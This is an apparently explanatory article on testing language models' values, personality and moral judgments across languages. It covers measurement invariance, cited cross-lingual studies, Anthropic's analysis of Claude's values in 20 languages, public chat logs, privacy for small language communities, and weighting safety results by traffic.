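| How did the researchers count answers that neither helped nor refused? | They counted garbled answers as unsafe. |
| Did people check the judge in both languages? | They checked only its labels for English answers. |
| Could the measure have shown a gap in the other direction? | The researchers left out every request that failed in English. |
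| Do other models show the same gap? | Only one company's models do. |
| How did the model treat harmless requests? | It refused 20 percent in English and 2 percent in Bengali. |
| Would Bengali speakers send requests like these? | The requests are formal translations about American subjects. |

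## Testing values, personality and moral judgment in several languages

There is no correct score for extraversion, and no correct opinion on how much adults owe their parents. When a model's answers to such questions differ between languages, researchers can't simply mark one wrong, as they can when a model explains, in any language, how to get a forged driver's license. They first have to check that both versions of the test measure the same thing.

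### From a questionnaire to a test of a model

Most of these studies use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A person rates statements such as "I like parties" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the psychologist averages the ratings of the statements about each trait. To test a model, researchers put the statements in a prompt, ask for a number and usually repeat the request many times.

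Models often decline to answer questions from psychological questionnaires, for example because an AI can't attend a party. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues gave six models 777 questions from 21 questionnaires and got usable answers only 70 percent of the time. Telling the models to answer as someone taking a psychological test raised this to 90 percent, but it also raised some scores by an average of 3.3 percent of the maximum and lowered others by 2.1 percent. A model's measured "personality" therefore depends partly on how researchers prompt it to answer, even in one language.

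### Three levels of comparability

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same trait in the same way in every group that takes it. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between groups. Psychologists usually check it with a simple formula for each statement:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + chance

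The loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. In the invented example below, the English formula for "I like parties" is 1 + 1 × sociability. Two respondents have sociability levels of 1 and 3, whichever language they use.

| What the two languages share | Formula in language B | Answers in English | Answers in language B |
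|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only (configural invariance) | 1 + 0.5 × sociability | 2 and 4 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Structure and loadings (metric invariance) | 2 + 1 × sociability | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Structure, loadings and intercepts (scalar invariance) | 1 + 1 × sociability | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

Two language versions of a questionnaire share a structure when the same statements belong to the same trait in both. If that is all they share, the gap between the two respondents shrinks from 2 points to 1 in language B, although neither respondent has changed. If the loadings are also equal, the gap stays at 2 points, but both respondents seem a point more sociable in language B. A claim such as "the model is more sociable in Chinese" compares average scores, so it requires scalar invariance.

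Intercepts can differ because translation changed a statement's meaning. If the translation of "I like parties" is closer to "I don't mind parties", more people will agree with it. Intercepts can also differ because respondents use the scale differently, for example by agreeing with almost everything. Reversed statements help detect this. If a model gives 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", its answers probably reflect a tendency to agree rather than a trait.

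A study of one model can't test for invariance in the usual way, which requires many respondents with different levels of the trait. A hundred runs of the same model are more like one person filling in the questionnaire a hundred times. Researchers can use a version of the questionnaire that psychologists have validated on speakers of the other language, but it may still work differently for models, which may not have a personality at all.

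### English and Chinese prompts

In June 2025, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, in versions from 2023 and early 2024, gave more group-oriented answers in Chinese than in English. According to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026), each model did every task 100 times in each language, starting afresh each time.

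In one task, the models picked pairs of overlapping circles to represent how close a person is to family or colleagues, and they chose more overlap when prompted in Chinese. In Chinese, they also attributed people's behavior more to the situation and less to personality. Given the premises that everything made of plants is healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, they were more likely in Chinese to reject the conclusion that cigarettes are healthy, though it follows logically.

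The difference also appeared in practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives the example of two insurance slogans, one promising the customer peace of mind and the other promising the customer's family a future. GPT leaned toward the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that each task had only 4 to 12 items. This is a serious weakness, because running four logic puzzles a hundred times shows how reliably a model answers those four, but not whether it would treat other puzzles the same way. Sun and Wang also say the researchers withheld the items, so outsiders can't check whether the Chinese and English versions match.

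Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four tasks and gave them to eight newer models, including versions of GPT and ERNIE. They found no overall effect of prompt language and concluded that the earlier differences came from particular tasks and models.

Sun and Wang's own results are less clear. Language made a statistically significant difference in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and task, where chance alone would produce one or two. For the task about explaining behavior, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have hidden the difference they were looking for. Together, the two studies support the claim that language affects some models on some tasks, but not that a general "Chinese" way of thinking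 appears whenever someone writes in Chinese.

### Which values change with the language

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The author translated the prompts and asked the models to score "how important and positive" various topics are for society from 0 to 100, collecting 20 answers for each combination of model, topic and language.

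In Arabic, the models generally scored homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower, and Islam, Christianity and religion higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi and in no other language, which a study that recorded only scores would have missed.

The wording makes the Arabic result hard to interpret. "Important" and "positive" are separate questions, since someone can consider Islam very important to a society without approving of it. "Society" may also suggest a different place in Arabic. A model could give Islam a higher score because it interprets the word as Egypt instead of the United States, even if its answers about each country would be the same in both languages. The author warns that translation doesn't perfectly preserve meaning and that the results don't prove that the model has a separate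 set of values for each language.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, took 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey of people's beliefs, in professional translations that interviewers had already used in eight languages. They asked every question in 5,760 ways, varying the language, the order of the answers and small details of formatting. Of more than 30 open models, only seven were consistent enough for the full test.

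The table shows how much knowing the language reduced uncertainty about the answer, averaged over the seven models. Zero means the language made no difference, and the maximum is about 1.58 bits. The last column gives Qwen2.5-72B's most common answer in each of the eight languages.

| Statement, shortened | Effect of language (bits) | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.56 | 3 agree, 4 neutral, 1 disagree |
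| Children have a duty to care for ill parents | 0.43 | 5 agree, 2 neutral, 1 disagree |
| Work comes before spare time | 0.39 | 3 neutral, 5 disagree |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1 agree, 7 disagree |
| Homosexual couples are equally good parents | 0.15 | 8 agree |
| Taxes should help prevent pollution | 0.14 | 8 agree |
| Employers should favor men over women | 0.12 | 8 disagree |

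Labat and colleagues suggest that companies train models to avoid discrimination and harm, which could make answers about equality and the environment the same in every language. Training may cover work and family less, so the prompt's language could affect those answers more. A team's conclusion about whether language matters would therefore depend on which topics it chose, such as equality or family duty.

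Even these seven models were not very consistent. With answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, a model gave its most common answer to a question only 64 to 77 percent of the time on average. The order of the answer options affected responses about as much as the language did, before a correction for the much larger number of possible orders. A study that uses one order per language could easily mistake the effect of order for a difference in values.

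### Personality scales

Xie and colleagues also compared personality and other psychological scores in eight languages. They machine-translated the questionnaires, and two researchers checked a sample. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from English by 5 to 20.2 percent of the maximum, where 5 percent is a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

That isn't much larger than the effect of the instruction to act as a test taker, which alone moved 26 subscales by at least 4 percent. Each subscale also had seven chances to differ from English, one for each of the other languages. The largest gap, which is harder to dismiss, was in Arabic, where models scored 20.2 percent higher on how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love. But religious phrases are common in everyday Arabic, so agreeing with such a statement may be a weaker sign of devotion than it is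 in English. The intercept could therefore differ even if the translation is accurate.

Other studies use questionnaires that psychologists had already adapted into different languages. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) gave GPT-3 existing versions of a ten-item Big Five test (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) in ten languages. The test has two statements per trait, one of them reversed, so the researchers could check whether the model contradicted itself. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses established Russian versions of several inventories. More than one of them measures traits such as narcissism, so their results can be compared. If a model seems narcissistic on one Russian test and modest on another, neither score is good evidence about the model.

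A validated translation reduces the risk of mistranslation, but the way a test was adapted can also affect scores. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) had GPT-4 answer as South Koreans or Americans on English and Korean versions of the ten-item test. When each group used its own language, the simulated Koreans scored lower on all five traits, as real participants had. The researchers note that such a gap could come from the people or from how psychologists adapted the test, so they kept the language the same and changed only the nationality. Almost all the differences remained, whether the test was in English or Korean. The model had evidently learned each nationality's typical scores, or at least a stereotype of them, and could reproduce them without a change of language.

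### Moral dilemmas

Dilemmas are closer than questionnaires to what users ask about. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

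Such a result doesn't show whether the language of the story or the language of the model's reasoning made the difference. The researchers machine-translated each dilemma and had nine models judge both versions, reasoning in English or in Chinese, for four combinations, including an English story with Chinese reasoning. The table shows how much each change shifted the share of verdicts against the person asking.

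| Dilemmas | Changing the story's language | Changing the reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Chinese test | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |

Measured by the overall share of guilty verdicts, the language of reasoning seems to matter twice as much as the language of the story. But that share stays the same if translating the story turns ten verdicts from guilty to innocent and ten others from innocent to guilty. When the researchers counted each changed verdict, the two languages mattered about equally on the Reddit dilemmas. On the Chinese dilemmas, four models changed more verdicts with the story's language than with the reasoning language. Changing the reasoning language moved verdicts more consistently in one direction, usually toward leniency when the models reasoned in Chinese.

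Besides setting the language, the instruction told the model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so the model might have been playing a Chinese person. When Li and colleagues asked for Chinese reasoning but English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English reasoning, and some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. When only the models that complied were counted, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2 to 1.6.

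Li and colleagues found little sign that the models had different moral priorities in each language. The considerations that made a verdict harsher, such as harm to someone, stayed in nearly the same order (an average correlation of 0.88). What changed most was how severe the models were overall. This resembles a difference in intercepts, and it is a good reason not to describe a model as having "Chinese morals" because it is more forgiving in Chinese. (Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, but that doesn't show that models do so for the same reason.)

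In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open models with human judgments in six languages. They used translated tests and also UniMoral, whose judgments came from speakers of each language. They report agreement with the majority judgment as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
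| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that translation can't be the main reason for the English advantage, since the advantage also appears with native judgments. Their argument about translation is convincing, but the Hindi score is suspiciously low. If half of the actions were permissible, a model that gave the same verdict every time would score 0.33. The Hindi result might therefore reflect a tendency to choose one answer, or trouble following the instructions, more than a clash with Indian values. The share of each verdict in each language would distinguish between these explanations. English also didn't lead on the Chinese-origin test, where the highest score was in Russian, at only 0.51.

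### What a difference could mean

A model may answer a question differently in Hindi and in English for at least three reasons. It may have learned different values from text in the two languages. It may infer from the language where the user lives and adapt its answer, as a careful adviser would. Or the translation may have changed the question's meaning.

In an invented example, a model rates the statement "A son should pay for his parents' care" at 50 out of 100 in English and 70 in Hindi. Different explanations for this gap predict different results when researchers test more versions of the statement.

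| Version | Adapts to the user | Values depend on language | Item changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hindi | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| English, "I live in India" | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Hindi, "I live in the United States" | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Hindi, corrected by bilingual readers | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Stating the user's country in an English prompt tests whether the model is adapting to the user. Correcting the translation distinguishes between the other two explanations. More than one explanation can be true, so real results will often be mixed. Correcting the translation may not remove every difference in meaning, since Hindi words for "duty" have associations that the English word lacks.

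*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* varied both language and country. ChatGPT-4o read descriptions, in English or Chinese, of a person with signs of depression who lived in China or the United States. It rated the depression slightly higher in English than in Chinese (68.2 to 66.7), but also higher for people in China than in the United States (68.6 to 66.3). It was also more likely to recommend a therapist in English (81.2 to 72.3), while the country made no significant difference. These results are poorly explained by the model assuming that people described in Chinese live in China, because Chinese text would then have raised the depression rating instead of lowering it.

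The magazine The Argument found that models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them, which is further evidence that models don't simply tell users what most speakers of their language believe. Asked whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, models that answered usually agreed strongly, compared with 12 percent of people in the World Values Survey.

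Lu and colleagues asked a model, in English, to play a Chinese person. This is a weaker control than stating the user's country, because it shows that the model can imitate a pattern on request but not that a Chinese prompt triggers the same process. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether answers given in a persona are interchangeable with answers given in the language itself. They used 600 questions about relationships and work, and had eight models answer either in one of 12 non-English languages or in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

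When models played a Korean speaker in English, they gave less concrete advice and recommended confronting the other person more often than when they answered in Korean. Asked about a boyfriend who always replies "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 suggested an ultimatum in the English role-play but a gentle explanation when it answered in Korean. The Korean questions were machine-translated, and the researchers translated the answers back before comparing them, so translation may explain part of the Korean answers' softer tone. Either way, a team can't use the role-play as a substitute for testing in Korean.

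*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* provides the clearest case of translation changing a term's meaning. It compared how seven models rate humans and AI. In English, the models favored AI on productivity and humans on emotional perceptiveness. In Chinese, neither difference was statistically significant. A back-translation check had flagged the Chinese wording of both qualities. *Gāoxiào* stresses efficiency rather than output, and *shàn jiě rén yì* is closer to being considerate than to noticing emotions. Without that check, the researchers could have reported two cultural differences that may come only from the choice of words. The models also favored humans on intrinsic worth less strongly in Chinese than in English, and the check had found no problem with that wording.

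Adapting a question for a model can also change what it asks. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) gives models a survey of cultural values, with "Do you feel" changed to "Does the average person feel" so that the models would answer. The new wording asks for an estimate of other people's feelings, and a model might reasonably assume that the average person is American when the question is in English and lives in China when it is in Chinese. It could then answer both versions correctly without having any values of its own.

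Differences may also come from how well a model writes in each language. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) found that differences in the values models expressed were related to their skill at generating text. Before treating an unusual answer in Hindi as evidence of a model's values, a team should check that the model can explain the question in Hindi.

### Whether models think in English

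A model that translated every question into English internally might apply the same values in every language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for such a step in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They used the logit lens, a method that shows which words a model is closest to producing at each of the layers through which it processes text. With sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, words that carry much of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English and only later in the target language.

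They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's output by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal state. Patterns calculated from English text worked better than those from text in the language the model was reading and writing. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows that the English-like form affects the model's output.

English probably has this role because of the training data. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes earlier work in which Llama 2, trained mostly on English, used English internally, while models trained on Japanese and English tended to use Japanese. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites further studies that found that multilingual models usually default to English internally.

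These findings may help explain why models give similar answers about equality in every language. They don't show that the models reproduce English speakers' opinions, because an internal form close to the English word "duty" could still carry associations learned from Hindi text. The conversion to English meaning also can't be complete, because Labat's models answered questions about work and family differently in different languages.

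### Which languages researchers test

No survey seems to have counted the languages used in research on models' values and personality, so the closest evidence is how individual papers describe the field. Labat and colleagues write that most studies of models' political views asked questions in English, and that the multilingual ones relied on machine translation. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) says that earlier work with the World Values Survey was also mostly in English. Both papers were pointing out a gap in earlier research, so their descriptions are not neutral counts.

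The languages of some well-known tests and recent studies give a more concrete picture.

| Test or study | Languages | Source of the non-English items |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS and MoralExceptQA (moral judgment) | English | None |
| CMoralEval (moral judgment) | Chinese | Chinese originals |
| UniMoral (moral judgment) | Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish | Available natively in all six |
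| Labat and colleagues (values) | Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Professional translations |
| Xie and colleagues (personality and related scales) | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish | Machine translation, partly checked |
| Won and Hu (advice) | English and 12 others, from Europe, the Middle East and East Asia | Machine translation |

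*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté) covers 11 languages with 63 translated survey items, so the most recent work is no longer confined to English. But the multilingual studies in the table mostly cover the same large languages. None includes Bengali, Indonesian or Swahili, and only one includes Hindi.

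## Checking test results against real conversations

Researchers who write their own test items can keep everything except the language the same. In real conversations, the people, their requests and their wording vary along with the language, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference. But only real conversations can show whether users also encounter a difference found in a test.

### How Anthropic measured values in real use

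Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares Claude's answers in 20 languages. It builds on a list of values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues compiled in *Values in the Wild*. They started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts.

A Claude model then named the values in each answer, meaning any considerations about what is good or desirable that seem to influence the answer. For example, if someone complains that their job doesn't match their role and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label could be "personal agency". The labels describe what Claude writes, so they don't depend on whether a model can really hold values.

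This produced 3,307 values, and human reviewers found that the labels fit the conversations 98.8 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues also found that Claude's values depend heavily on the request. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Claude also often repeated a value the user had stated, such as "authenticity". A comparison of languages therefore has to account for what people ask and what they say they care about.

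For the July study, the researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The researchers split the sample equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

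The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together. Answers labeled "warm" are often also labeled "encouraging", but less often "rigorous", so warmth and rigor became opposite ends of one axis. Four such axes account for 15 percent of the variation between conversations that remains after the statistical controls.

The four axes reflect real patterns, because they capture more of the variation than the roughly 1.2 percent (4/339) that any four axes would capture if the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally. But they leave out most of the variation. For example, two languages could have the same position on all four axes even if Claude appeals to duty toward parents more often in one than in the other. The list of values came from a random sample of all traffic, so it may also be missing values that matter mainly to speakers of less common languages.

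### What differed between languages

The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest toward each end of an axis.

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth and rigor | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigor: English and Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candor and execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

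Claude's responses differed most across languages in warmth and rigor, and in candor and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humor, and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Its candor in Dutch included admitting its own errors. Execution means focusing on results and a finished product.

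More warmth tended to come with less rigor, but The Decoder reports that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. A language in the middle of the depth-brevity or candor-execution axis could therefore have plenty of both traits or little of either.

Anthropic's written findings include the sizes of the differences between models but not between languages. Opus 4.7 was 0.23 standard deviations toward depth and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward brevity, a gap of 0.37. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would lean more toward depth than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The gap is small in any one conversation, but users often seem to notice such differences. Users have commented, for example, that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models.

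Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a language difference in a sample this large. With about 15,000 conversations per language, the standard error of the gap between two languages is roughly 0.011 standard deviations. A gap of 0.03 standard deviations would be statistically significant, though no user would notice it.

Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality. The company hasn't tested this. The Hindi answer could list the same flaws more politely, and a reader used to that style might understand it well. It would be a more serious problem if the Hindi answer left out some of the flaws.

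The causes are also unknown. Training a model to express consistent values may work better in languages with more training data, or the text in some languages may include more professional writing. Claude may also be following real differences in how people talk to each other, and some users may want it to.

### What the controls achieve

Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values. In the invented example below, Claude gives warm answers to 80 percent of requests for personal advice and 30 percent of requests for editing, whatever the language.

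| Language | Personal advice | Editing | Warm answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 70% of requests | 30% of requests | 65% |
| English | 30% of requests | 70% of requests | 45% |

The 20-point gap that makes Claude seem much warmer in Hindi without controls comes entirely from differences in what people ask for. Comparing advice with advice and editing with editing removes the gap. Anthropic still found differences after controls of this kind, so a different mix of tasks and topics probably isn't the main explanation for those differences.

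Requests in the same category can still differ in ways that affect the answer. A first-time shop owner and a consultant may both ask for feedback on a business plan and both say they want to be efficient. The shop owner may sound nervous, and Claude may respond to that. If more of the people who write in Hindi are like the shop owner, Claude will seem warmer in Hindi even after the controls.

People also choose when to use each language. Someone in Delhi might use English for work and Hindi for family matters, so a sample of Hindi conversations may overrepresent some speakers or some parts of their lives.

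The control for user values probably misses much of what users convey. To protect users' privacy, *Values in the Wild* counted only values that they stated explicitly, and 54.9 percent of conversations had none. If the July study used a similar rule, its control could account for "I want honest criticism" but not for a hesitant tone.

Controlling for the user's values can also remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. For example, Claude's warm first answer in Hindi might encourage a user to talk about family, and the labeler might then record "family" as one of the user's values. Using only the values in the user's first message would avoid this.

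### Whether the labels mean the same in every language

Sonnet 4.6 labeled all the conversations, including its own. Like any model judge, it could create a false gap between languages, for example by detecting politeness more readily in Hindi than in Russian. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labeling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out remaining bias.

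That is a sensible check because the content stays the same, so a change in the labels would suggest a problem with the labeler. But a translated conversation may lack the features that mislead the labeler. Everyday Arabic, for example, contains many religious phrases that a labeler might take as a sign of warmth, and few of them would appear in a conversation translated from English. Native speakers could look for this problem by labeling untranslated conversations from people who had consented.

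Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which advises outside researchers who use the company's conversation analysis tool, gives more reasons for caution. The tool's published accuracy figures cover its descriptions of topics, not its judgments of model behavior or users' emotions. The appendix also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question doesn't let it answer "none". Labeling each value as present or absent, as the July study did, gives Claude that option.

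Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered more than one topic. If each conversation has only one topic label, the control for topic will be wrong for part of those conversations.

The way a study labels mixed-language conversations can also affect its results. If it counts a conversation in romanized Hindi with English words as Hindi, the casual tone could raise the warmth measured for Hindi. If it counts the conversation as English, the Hindi group will mostly contain people who write in Hindi script, who may prefer a more formal style. A study could report mixed conversations as a separate group, or at least repeat the analysis without them.

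### Comparisons in public logs

Outside researchers can make similar comparisons with public logs, where they can read the messages. In *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* (Irish for "Do you speak Irish?"), Creo compared 28 European languages, not including Russian, using 781,376 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Creo dropped conversations whose opening message had fewer than five words because the language detector often got them wrong, such as when it labeled "Test" as Estonian.

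Creo used a program that places messages with similar meanings close together, and found that the messages did not group by language. Creo concludes that people discuss similar topics in every language. However, if half of Polish users asked about homework and only a tenth of Danish users did, messages in the two languages could still overlap almost completely. The result suggests that few topics are specific to one language, but some may be more common in one language than another, so researchers still need to control for topic.

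Languages with more conversations also tended to have more user words per conversation, with a correlation of 0.51. English users wrote 89 words per conversation on average, Finnish users 57 and Estonian users 44. Part of the gap could come from grammar, since Finnish and Estonian often express in one word what takes several in English. Message counts avoid that problem and differ less, with 3.7 per conversation in English, 4.0 in Finnish and 3.4 in Estonian.

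Toxicity scores varied too, with English, Dutch and Swedish among the highest. The scores come from OpenAI's automatic moderation tool, so a low score could mean that users are polite or that the tool misses insults in that language. Creo also trained a model to estimate whether users were satisfied, and found higher satisfaction in Romance languages and lower in Eastern European ones. The model was right 82 percent of the time. If its errors are more common in some languages, or if people there express thanks differently, some of the gap may not reflect a real difference in satisfaction.

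Public logs provide more direct evidence on the role of users' phrasing. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much ChatGPT and its users copy each other's style in eight languages in WildChat. For each kind of word, the score is:

P(reply contains it, given that the previous message does) − P(reply contains it)

For example, if 60 percent of all replies contain a negation such as "not", but 70 percent of replies to messages with a negation contain one, the score is 0.10. The table gives average scores for English and for two collections of conversations between people.

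| Speaker | Function words, such as pronouns and prepositions | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, replying to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People, replying to each other | 0.020 to 0.036 | 0.103 to 0.132 |

In all eight languages, ChatGPT matched its users much more than they matched it. The users matched ChatGPT about as much as people match each other. On function words, ChatGPT's score ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, roughly two to three times the users' score.

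The high score for nouns is partly unavoidable, because an answer to a question about a company will usually contain the word "company". Function words are better evidence of style. The ranking of languages is less certain because the word lists differ. Chinese, Russian and Turkish have no articles, for instance, so their averages leave out that category.

Blevins's result suggests that some differences in a model's answers across languages may come from the users. If Hindi speakers write more warmly than Russian speakers, a model that copies style might answer more warmly in Hindi even if it hasn't learned separate habits for each language. This is a guess for Claude, because the WildChat conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Blevins did not measure warmth.

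### Joining logs and experiments

Claude Opus 4.6 was in both Anthropic's study of conversation logs and *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a controlled test in which models generally scored abortion lower and religion higher in Arabic. That result and Claude's warmth in the Arabic logs both suggest that language affects answers, but neither confirms the other, because a model can change its tone without changing its opinions.

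A better approach is to take prompts from real users who have agreed to share them and send each prompt in several languages. The invented results below show the share of warm answers to requests for feedback.

| Original author | Sent in Hindi | Sent in English |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi-speaking users | 60% | 52% |
| English-speaking users | 48% | 40% |

A log would show only the two rates, 60 percent and 40 percent, a gap of 20 points. Changing the language of the same prompts moves the rate by 8 points. The other 12 points come from differences between the prompts, such as what the users ask and how they phrase it.

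This design has two weaknesses. Half of the prompts are translations, and translation may have changed their tone, so bilingual readers should check them. Only the first message is easy to reuse, because the user's later messages respond to answers that the model may not give this time. A team that wants longer conversations could ask volunteers to continue them.

Native speakers can instead rewrite situations taken from a log. Suppose a log contains many requests for feedback on plans for small shops. The researchers write a fact sheet for a tea stall that gives the rent, expected number of customers and owner's savings, and they build three flaws into the plan. Hindi and Russian speakers then use the same facts to ask for feedback as they normally would.

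The team can count how many of the three flaws the model mentions in each language. Then it can show the feedback to native speakers and ask them how likely the stall is to succeed. Another group in each country should make the same estimate from the fact sheet alone, in case people in one country are more optimistic to begin with. This would directly test whether a warmer answer gives users a better impression of the same plan.

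Researchers who can't see private conversations may still be able to learn which situations are common. In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, submit questions about Claude conversations. Claude answered them using samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each, and the groups received only counts and short descriptions of clusters of similar conversations. They had first tried their questions on WildChat to spot bad ones without using Claude users' data.

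A team could use a company's counts to choose the situations and WildChat to see how people phrase such requests. To measure how common something is, the team should use questions with fixed answers rather than cluster sizes, because two runs of the clustering on the same data produce different groups.

### Privacy in small language communities

Removing names may not protect people who write in a language with few speakers. Reporting that someone asked about leaving a violent husband identifies nobody if the language is English, but if the language is spoken mainly in a few villages, neighbors could suspect a particular woman, especially if the report also gives her age or job.

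Anthropic's guide to privacy risks calls this small-group disclosure. It sets no fixed size for a safe group, because the risk depends on the subject. Narrowing a result to 20 people who like swimming does much less harm than narrowing it to 20 people who want to end a relationship. Anthropic drops any cluster with too few users or conversations, and its staff read every description before outside researchers receive it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

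Hiding a small count doesn't always keep it secret. If a report gives a total of 5,000 conversations about divorce and the counts for 19 of 20 languages add up to 4,994, anyone can work out that the hidden count is 6. Researchers can prevent this by hiding a second count or rounding the total.

After the test at Imperial, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users in future studies. That protects people better, but it will remove more results about small languages, which researchers already know least about. A team can keep some of those results by using broader topics ("family" instead of "divorce") or a longer period. If the team needs more detail, it can recruit volunteers who understand what it will publish.

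Public logs need similar care even though anyone can download them. Someone can search for a quoted sentence and find the whole conversation, so describing a sensitive message or writing a similar one is safer than quoting it.

### Weighting results by traffic

Equal-sized samples from each language are good for comparing languages, but their plain average doesn't describe typical use. In Anthropic's study, each language makes up 5 percent of the sample, whatever its share of traffic. The finding that "Claude leans toward caution in English" therefore compares English with the average language, not the average conversation.

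The same problem affects safety results. In this invented example, a team tests a model in three languages.

| Language | Share of traffic | Unsafe response rate | Contribution to the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 1% | 0.45 points |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1.00 point |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.50 points |

The unweighted average is (1 + 2 + 10) / 3 = 4.3 percent. Weighting each rate by traffic gives 0.45 + 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.95 percent. The weighted figure is the better estimate of how often harmful requests get unsafe help overall if such requests are equally common in each language. Otherwise, the team should weight by each language's share of harmful requests. With shares of 40, 45 and 15 percent, the average would be 2.8 percent.

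The team must still report the 10 percent, because that is the rate speakers of language C face. Language C accounts for 5 percent of the traffic but about a quarter of the unsafe answers. The average also gives the company little reason to help its speakers. Lowering the rate in language B from 2 to 1 percent would reduce the average to 1.45 percent, the same as eliminating every unsafe answer in language C.

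Traffic can also change. The problem could be why Language C's share is small, if some of its speakers have switched to English.

Testing the same number of requests in every language gives a usable rate for each, and the team can then weight those rates by traffic. If the team instead sampled 1,000 harmful requests in proportion to traffic, only 50 would be in language C. Five unsafe answers out of 50 would give a measured rate of 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent.
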